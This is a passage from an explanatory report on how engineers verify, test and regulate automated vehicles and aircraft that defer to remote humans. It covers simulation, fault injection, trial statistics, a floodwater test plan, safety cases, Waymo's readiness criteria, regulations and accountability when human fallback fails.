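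Other tools estimate the probability that a network will give an unsafe answer. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on that probability for ACAS Xu. Such bounds could help engineers allow for sensor error, but they depend on how likely the engineers assume each input to be. If rain makes large errors more common than assumed, the true probability may lie outside the bounds.

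Camera software is harder to verify than a collision avoidance network with five inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that a leading tool failed to finish 5% of 60,000 checks on image classifiers within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each. Those checks tested only whether tiny changes to a picture could alter its label. Engineers cannot directly state the property they would most like to prove, because nobody has a formula that defines "water 40 centimetres deep" in pixel values.

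Engineers can still prove properties of the software that uses the camera's output. Zheng and colleagues recommend a written contract for each component, stating the conditions it needs and what it should deliver when they are met. A water detector's contract might require a clean lens and rain below a certain rate. If those conditions do not hold, the detector should output "unknown", and a proof about the rest of the system can cover what the car does next.

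### Testing with simulators, faults and people

Engineers need other methods for what they cannot prove. Each suits some storm tests and not others.

| Method | A storm test it can perform | A storm test it cannot perform |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario simulation | Vary rain, speed and flood position across 100,000 approaches | Show that real water looks like simulated water to the camera |
| Rare-event search | Find a mix of glare, spray and a late answer that sends the car into the water | Find a danger the simulator leaves out, such as a missing manhole cover |
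| Fault injection | Freeze the camera picture just before the car reaches the water | Show how often storms freeze the picture |
| Silent trial | Count how often the software would have asked during real storms | Show how following traffic would have reacted to a stop |
| Human trial | Measure how well tired staff judge water from a blurred picture | Reproduce a city-wide emergency with every consequence real |

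#### Simulation and the search for rare failures

In a useful simulation, the system's decisions change what happens next. In a flood test, for example, if the car slows down earlier, the simulated water should come into view more slowly and the car behind should get closer. Hobbs and colleagues criticise spacecraft tests that replay recorded data, because the software's choices cannot affect a recording. They propose starting with a simple model, moving to a more detailed one, then connecting the vehicle's own processor, and finally adding real sensors and actuators.

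Random simulations spend most of their time on easy cases. Adaptive stress testing instead uses an algorithm to choose disturbances, such as a gust or a late response, one step at a time. It rewards the algorithm for getting closer to a failure through plausible events. The survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cites a 2018 paper on a version of this method that compares collision avoidance systems.

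A search of this kind shows how a system can fail but not how often, because the test cases are chosen to cause failures. Engineers can estimate a failure rate by simulating difficult cases more often than they occur in reality, then weighting the results to correct for the difference. If heavy rain occurs on 1% of real trips but in half of the simulated ones, each failure in heavy rain should count as one-fiftieth of a failure. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the assumed 1%.

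#### Fault injection

In fault injection, engineers break part of a system to see how the rest responds. They might cut the radio link halfway through an answer, or feed in a false sensor reading. Hobbs and colleagues suggest adding faulty sensors and actuators to their hardware tests, but have not yet done so.

Injecting the original fault is a better test than injecting one of its effects. Boeing's simulator test of unwanted trim on the 737 MAX would have been more realistic if it had simulated a false angle-of-attack reading, which would have set off all the warnings together.

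#### Silent trials

In a silent trial, software runs in a vehicle that a person is driving. It receives live sensor data and records what it would have done, but cannot control the vehicle. Testers can see how it responds to real storms at little risk, and can find cases where it would have failed to request human help or requested it needlessly.

The driver's choices still determine what input the software receives. If the software would have stopped 60 metres before the water but the driver carries on, nobody learns whether the stop would have caused a crash or what a remote assistant would have answered. Comparing the software with the driver can also mislead, because a driver who crosses safely may have been lucky.

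#### Trials with people

Aircraft designers must state how they expect a crew to respond to each failure. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, notes that crews do not always respond as expected. Manufacturers can test their assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but the industry has no established guide for validating them. After the 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked two SAE International committees to address the problem, and a subcommittee has begun drafting reports.

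Human trials also need situations that no checklist or procedure covers, so that researchers can measure how well people cope without one. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or set procedure covered the malfunction.

Some trials test the person, the vehicle and the link between them together. In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) evaluated a delivery vehicle with an on-board monitor that can pass decisions to a remote operator, first in a laboratory and then on a test track. Their method assumes a fast, reliable network, so a test of storm conditions would have to weaken or cut that network while the operator was deciding.

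### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, engineers look for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For large n this gives a simple rule:

highest failure rate consistent with no failures ≈ 3/n

Showing that a car misses fewer than one flood in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. If the car misses one flood, the number of trials needed rises to about 4,700.

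Trials in the same storm are not independent. A thousand cars may encounter the same kind of rain, under the same clouds, with the same version of the software. If the camera works well in that rain, nearly all of them will succeed, but the next storm may be different. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how many independent trials the results are worth:

equivalent independent trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

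n is the total number of encounters, m is the number in each storm, and ρ measures how similar results are within a storm, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The table uses an invented ρ of 0.1 and assumes 1,000 encounters with no failures.

| Storms | Encounters in each | Equivalent independent trials | Highest failure rate consistent with the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 26% |
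| 10 | 100 | 92 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 10 | 526 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

With this ρ, one storm provides no more evidence than ten independent trials, however many cars drive through it. Testing in more storms, cities and seasons helps far more than sending more cars through the same storm.

Simulation can produce millions of trials, but they all share the simulator's errors. If simulated water always reflects street lights and real muddy water doesn't, a million successful trials are evidence of a low failure rate only in simulation.

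### A test plan for "stop and ask at water of unknown depth"

The following plan, with invented limits, applies these methods to one rule for a driverless car. Engineers first have to make the rule precise enough to fail:

- The car must stop at least five metres before standing water that covers its lane, unless it has good evidence that the water is less than 10 centimetres deep.
- It must ask a remote assistant and stay out of the water until it has a valid answer.
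- An answer expires 30 seconds after the assistant saw the picture, or sooner if the water rises.
- After 60 seconds without a valid answer, the car must leave the way it came if that route is clear. Otherwise it must stay put, switch on its hazard lights and call for staff.

With the reaction time and wet-road braking rate used earlier, a car at 40 mph must detect the water from at least 54 metres away to stop five metres short of it. If it cannot, it must drive more slowly in rain.

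| What could go wrong | Target | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Car enters without a valid answer | Under 1 in 1,000 encounters | 3,000 independent encounters without a failure |
| Car stops for water under 10 centimetres deep | Under 1 in 20 encounters | Silent trials with measured depths |
| Assistant wrongly answers "go" | Under 1 in 100 answers at impassable water | 300 independent answers without this error |
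| Fallback fails after silence | Under 1 in 100 uses | 300 independent uses without a failure |

The testing then proceeds in stages:

1. **Prove the logic.** The rule has only a few states, such as driving, waiting and leaving, so a program can check every possible order of events. It should include an answer that arrives just as the time limit expires. This stage assumes that the car has detected the water.
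2. **Simulate and search.** Engineers vary the rain, light, traffic and water, then search for combinations that send the car in.
3. **Use a flooded test track.** Real cars approach a basin by day and night, under sprinklers, with clean and dirty lenses. Engineers inject faults into the sensor and its monitor separately and together.
4. **Test the assistants.** Managers mix pictures of known depth into ordinary shifts, including busy ones, without marking them as tests. The answers go to no real car.
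5. **Run silent trials.** The software rides along with human drivers through storms in several cities, while survey teams measure the water.

#### Wrong, late and missing answers

The track tests must cover bad answers as well as good ones.

| Answer | How to test it | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong "go" | Send "go" when the basin is 50 centimetres deep | Enter at walking pace, stop when water at the bumper reaches 15 centimetres, and back out |
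| Wrong "stop" | Send "stop" at a shallow puddle | Stay out, and record a needless delay |
| Late "go" | Raise the water, then deliver an answer based on the old picture | Discard it and ask again with a new picture |
| No answer | Cut the link, or leave the question in a queue | Begin the fallback after 60 seconds |
| No answer and no way back | Cut the link and park a car behind | Stay out of the water with hazard lights on, and keep trying to call staff |

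The wrong "go" is the hardest case. The built-in limit that guards against it here is a water sensor on the bumper. At 5 km/h the car takes about a metre to stop, so on a road that slopes down by one in 20, the water deepens only from about 15 centimetres to 20 before the car stops. The limit would not work at a sudden drop, and a test in a basin of still water cannot establish whether a current would push the car sideways.

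The first target takes the most work to meet. At ten minutes a run, 3,000 track tests would take 500 hours, but because they would all use the same basin, they would count for far fewer than 3,000 independent encounters. With ten encounters in each storm and the same ρ of 0.1, silent trials would need about 5,700 encounters spread over 570 storms. A company is unlikely to collect that many before it starts carrying passengers. It could begin with a weaker claim and tighter restrictions, such as avoiding known low points in heavy rain, and relax the restrictions as the evidence grows.

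Engineers should also decide in advance what will stop the trial. If a car enters deep water on its 2,000th encounter with a flood, they cannot fix the software, discard the failure and keep the other 1,999 successes, because the fix may have changed how the car behaves in those cases. They need to repeat the earlier tests and add new floods that nobody used to develop the fix.

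## The safety case and what regulators require

A safety case sets out the argument a company must make from its test results to a conclusion about safety. Someone then has to decide whether to accept that conclusion. The writers of a safety case divide a broad claim into smaller ones, state the conditions in which they apply, attach evidence to each and record the best reason to doubt them. Safety engineers call such a reason a defeater.

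### A safety case for asking about floodwater

The test plan for water of unknown depth could support the case below. All the rates are invented. The rates for stopping and advice are the plan's targets.

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The car ends up stranded or afloat in fewer than one in 500 encounters with impassable water | The three sub-claims together |
| Context | City streets with limits up to 40 mph, where a trained assistant answers from the car's camera pictures | Maps and staffing records |
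| Sub-claim on stopping | The car enters without a valid answer in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters | Proof of the logic, track tests, silent trials |
| Sub-claim on advice | Assistants wrongly answer "go" fewer than once in 100 answers | Pictures of known depth mixed into ordinary shifts |
| Sub-claim on the last limit | After a wrong "go", the bumper sensor fails to stop the car in time fewer than once in 20 entries | Track tests in a flooded basin |
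| Strongest rebuttal | One storm can blur the pictures, overload the assistants and create currents that the basin lacks | Counts of joint failures in real storms |

An encounter ends badly if the car enters without a valid answer, or if an assistant wrongly answers "go" and the sensor then fails:

0.001 + (0.01 × 0.05) = 0.0015, or 0.15%

This is within the limit of one in 500, or 0.2%, but the total reaches that limit if assistants wrongly answer "go" 2% of the time. If they do so 10% of the time during a real storm, the total is 0.6%, three times the limit.

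If the writers had left out the sub-claim on advice, the case would still read smoothly because the context already mentions a trained assistant. Reviewers tend to treat context as settled fact, like a speed limit, so they might not ask for evidence. But calling the assistant "trained" assumes that they will judge a blurred picture correctly late in a busy shift. Neither a training certificate nor a fast average response time shows that. Stating the person's error rate as a separate sub-claim, with the conditions in which testers measured it, makes the assumption explicit.

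The company can answer the rebuttal by testing in more storms, by adding a source such as a roadside water gauge, or by limiting the claim to light rain.

The calculation also shows that a safety case would be wrong to describe the assistant as an extra layer of protection in this design. A car that always turned back would face only the 0.1% risk of entering by mistake, provided that turning back was safe. Asking the assistant adds 0.05 percentage points of risk but reduces needless detours, which may be a worthwhile trade-off.

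### Aviation sets limits by severity

Aviation regulators limit how often a failure may occur according to how bad its effect would be. US guidance for large airliners uses the following limits.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a much smaller safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious injuries, or a crew too burdened to work reliably | 1 in 10 million |
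| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

A single failure must not cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA relaxes these requirements for some types of flying, under a principle it calls the safety continuum, so a small private aeroplane does not have to meet an airliner's limits.

Regulators approve the design before it enters service, and pilots and operators need separate approvals. For small aeroplanes, *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 "Pilot" and "Flightcrew" Requirements* (Cook, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that starts with the safe outcome a rule requires. The applicant then needs specific criteria for achieving that outcome, often from industry standards, and must show by analysis or testing that the design meets them.

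An assumption about pilots can enter this process as early as the severity rating. As the NTSB reported in 2019, Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", since it expected pilots to counter it. A major failure may occur 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and causes a catastrophe only if the crew fails to counter it. To meet the catastrophic limit, crews could fail no more than once in 10,000 faults:

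1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

Engineers would need about 30,000 independent pilot trials to show this, under the rule for trials without a failure. Nobody runs that many, so a rating that depends on the pilots is largely a judgement about how they will behave. The FAA acknowledges that traditional methods for assessing system failures do not consider the range of pilot behaviour and performance.

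Cook and colleagues argue that each aviation rule that refers to a pilot addresses a hazard, and that the hazard usually remains when nobody is aboard. For an uncrewed aircraft, a requirement that a "pilot of average skill" can achieve the stated performance becomes a requirement that the aircraft achieves it repeatedly. Rules about the information a crew needs would apply to a remote pilot's control station, but would no longer apply to a fully automated function that leaves nobody aboard with a duty.

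That last step needs care because if a designer wrongly decides that a function needs no human help, the aircraft may lack the displays and controls that a person would need to rescue it. Most of the paper's contributors work for companies that build aircraft or advise on them, and these companies benefit if existing rules can cover their designs.

### US road rules rely on the maker

US car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal official approves the design first. The standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes and lights. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a research project that examined how 81 of these standards apply to innovative designs, particularly those with automated driving systems. If a safety defect appears later, the manufacturer has to recall the vehicles, as Waymo did over problems with floods and construction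 zones. States can add their own controls, such as the permits California requires for driverless cars.

This approach lets companies improve software quickly, and regulators don't have to predict every hazard. But other road users bear the risk until someone discovers a fault, and the repair may not work, as happened with Waymo's school-bus recall. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo should have stopped operating around school buses until it had solved the problem.

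After-the-fact regulation also needs good data. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting crashes of the kind people typically report to police. IIHS, which US insurers fund, also said that the federal monitoring system needs improvement. It noted that no national rule requires companies to report how many miles their automated cars drive, and without that figure nobody can calculate a crash rate.

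The road rules have no equivalent of aviation's calculation for a human barrier. During testing, companies may rely on a person at the wheel. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the trained operator as a way to reduce risk, and says that Waymo examined the car's abilities in most detail when it was about to remove the operator. A remote assistant then does part of the operator's work, and no federal standard sets how often the assistant must be right. Recalls are poorly suited to this role because one assistant's wrong answer about a school bus is not obviously a vehicle defect, although a design that lets the car proceed on one answer might be.

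### Waymo's criteria for an acceptable risk

The US has no federal test of driving ability, so a company largely decides for itself when its software is ready. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to make that decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria proposed by Waymo's staff.

| Subject | Criteria |
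|---|---|
| Design and security | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
| Crashes | Collision avoidance testing; predicted collision risk; high-severity assessment; interactions with vulnerable road users |
| Ordinary driving | Impeded progress; compliance with the rules of the road |
| Known and newly found problems | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety |

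The industry usually defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows some risk to remain. Waymo compares its predicted collision rate per million miles with an adjusted human rate at each level of severity. Other criteria concern whether staff completed a process properly. No single criterion determines the decision to deploy, though single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

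Waymo covers fallback mainly under "impeded progress", where it compares the predicted rates of improper stops, slowings and strandings with its targets. Unlike a stop, which is temporary, a stranding requires someone to retrieve the car. The assessment covers places near high-speed routes, delays to other vehicles, cars that cannot finish a trip, and how much these events contribute to collisions. These measures are sensible and would capture much of what happened in the San Francisco blackout.

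Remote assistance gets less attention and is named only in a footnote, as part of "fleet response" in the operational layer of the service. Only four criteria cover that layer: system safety, verification and validation, risk management, and field safety. Favarò and colleagues give all four as examples of process-based criteria. No criterion explicitly covers the share of questions that agents answer wrongly, or how long cars wait for answers in an emergency. Waymo also holds separate reviews of operational readiness, which may cover both. The impeded-progress criterion belongs to the layer for the car's behaviour, although a shortage of agents can also strand cars.

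Each criterion has an owner, who reports to a committee of senior leaders. A safety board then approves the targets and the release. The board can restrict a release by capping the fleet's mileage or allowing fewer miles in a city where the rain is less predictable. A separate internal team writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets because they argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Favarò's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2026), the journal version, adds that companies could use the criteria for lower levels of automation if they also dealt with the human problems specific to those levels.

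#### What Koopman disputes

Phil Koopman distrusts safety arguments based on averages. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, he criticises companies' use of insurance data and says that insurance and risk management are "not safety". An insurer needs to know the total cost of claims, which can fall even if a car repeatedly endangers one group, such as children boarding buses.

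Favarò and colleagues at Waymo reject the choice between low overall crash rates and good conduct in individual events, and their criteria include both. The practical disagreement is over how many violations of one rule should stop a service when total crashes are low. Waymo kept operating near school buses, and Koopman thinks it should not have. Outsiders cannot check whether Waymo met its own standard, because the company has not published it.

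European rules face a similar problem with averages. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a common test, "positive risk balance", which in its formula requires the following at each level of injury:

k × system's injury rate < human drivers' injury rate

Here k is a safety factor, so if k is 2, the system must cause injuries at less than half the human rate. A car that prevented ten injuries by braking promptly and caused two by trusting bad advice could easily meet this requirement. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds it unclear how, in practice, the EU and UN rules for automated driving can address concerns beyond net accident statistics. With a separate claim about deference, like the one for floodwater, those two injuries would at least count against the system.

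### What current rules require of people and fallbacks

#### European Union

The European Union approves the automated system before sale. Under its 2022 regulation, a remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes, ask the vehicle to stop, or change its route, but may not drive it, so Tesla's remote driving at up to 10 mph would not fit that role. Someone standing within ten metres and in sight of the vehicle may move it by remote control at up to 6 km/h.

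The vehicle must recognise its operating limits, including those for rain and fog. The manufacturer must tell the approval authority what triggers a request to an operator. The vehicle must record each request and each input from the operator, with the time and place. The required data do not include the picture shown to the operator, though investigators would need it to judge a wrong answer.

Manufacturers using the EU's scheme for driverless vehicles may register no more than 1,500 of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical rules for automated valet parking, as a step towards lifting that cap for cars with the feature. These cars may park themselves at up to 30 km/h, and approval tests must show that a person outside the car can override or deactivate the system.

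#### United Nations

*Automated Driving Systems* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass/fail tests. Automated driving must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). This approach gives manufacturers room to use different designs, but the result depends heavily on how well an authority can challenge a safety case.

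The regulation adopted in June cannot take effect before 30 January 2027, because the treaty notice issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). It fails if more than a fifth of the parties object. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after adoption. A companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect only through each country's own rules (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In the United States, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft, including on how it might relate to future domestic action.

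The motoring federation FIA calls the UN regulations on automated driving systems a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). The working group expects at least two more rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

#### United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". A car that can issue a transition demand, which tells the user to take over, must give the user enough time to do so and remain safe if the user does not. The user is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but becomes responsible again once the transition period ends. A journey with no user able to take over needs a licensed operator. The government has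 aimed to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

#### Aviation

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes software that finishes learning before approval from software that keeps learning in service, and recommends starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap and the later automation framework are guidance, and neither sets a general time limit for handing control to a pilot. The framework calls for one system integrator to take responsibility for the entire aircraft system, including ground stations and outside services.

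The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much authority a person keeps over them. At Level 1, AI assists a person who keeps full authority. At Level 2, which EASA calls human-AI teaming, the system carries out decisions or makes some itself under a person's direction or supervision. At Level 3, a person either steps in only after an alert or does not supervise at all. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2, but not at Level 3, where a failed handover matters most. It took comments until February 2026 and planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

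Designers can use the results of applying ASTM International's guide F3758-26 in early discussions with a regulator, but following it does not prove compliance with any rule. The guide also assumes one human pilot in command of one aircraft, so it offers less help where one person oversees several aircraft.

| Rule or guidance | Who provides the fallback | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FAA framework and roadmap | The pilot or the system, depending on the task | Guidance |
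| EASA specifications | Depends on the level and the use | Proposal |
| ASTM F3758-26 | The designer's analysis decides | Published, voluntary |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The vehicle | In force, amended in March 2026 |
| UN Regulation 185 | The system, with a role for users in some designs | Awaiting the end of the objection period |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The vehicle, if its user does not respond | Passed, not fully in effect |

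### Who answers when deference fails

Lacher, Wing and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1*, consider aircraft that keep themselves apart automatically. They expect accountability for separation to shift from pilots and controllers towards the operator, the organisation that runs the flight. A company supplying separation services would answer to the operator, and perhaps to the regulator.

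Lacher and colleagues distinguish explicit accountability, which laws or contracts record, from implicit accountability, which people infer from training and common practice. They argue that aviation tolerates some ambiguity because people trust its investigations to reveal what went wrong and lead to corrections.

A reasonable way to divide accountability is by what each party could control:

- The maker chooses when the system asks, how long it waits and what limits remain after a wrong answer.
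- The operator chooses where and when vehicles run and how many people are available to help.
- The remote agent can give a careful answer within their training, using the picture and time available.
- The pilot or driver can answer for choices they had the information, time and controls to make.

In Austin, the agent was asked a simple question about a stationary scene, so it was fair to expect a correct answer. But Waymo designed the exchange so that one wrong answer could send the car past a loading bus. Under a 2017 Texas law, the owner of an automated driving system counts as its operator for traffic rules, whether or not anyone is aboard. The agent's answer of "No" would therefore not by itself make the violation the agent's traffic offence.

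Waymo both designs the system and runs the service, so responsibility is fairly simple to assign. If a carmaker licensed its software to a taxi company that hired an outside call centre, each could blame the others. The EU's valet parking rules make the manufacturer solely responsible for meeting the technical requirements even when another company runs the service. Liability for an injury is separate, and national courts may still divide it among several parties.

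#### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs blame for a system they barely controlled. The term compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the person protects the technology and its makers. On this view, a company can keep a person in the process mainly to have someone to blame.

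The Tempe crash supports this objection. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The car's operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Yet Uber had chosen the one-second braking delay and cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

Blame can also fall on people outside the vehicle. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, written after a Waymo car struck a child, Koopman criticised messages suggesting that the child, or perhaps the parent dropping the child off, was at fault. He urged Waymo to earn trust "instead of deflecting blame".

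Human decision-makers sometimes have real control and misuse it. The Uber operator would probably have had time to act if she had been watching the road, as her job required. Excusing every operator would give operators less reason to pay attention. It could also discourage useful deference, because a manufacturer held responsible for every human error might stop consulting people even when their advice would help.

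Both arguments can apply to the same crash, since holding an operator responsible for looking away does not excuse a company that designed a system to depend on the operator's constant attention. The objection is strongest when the person had no realistic chance to decide well, as with a driver warned two seconds before reaching a barrier, and weaker when the person understood the situation and had plenty of time. To tell these cases apart, investigators need a record of what the person could see, how long they had and what the system would have done without them.
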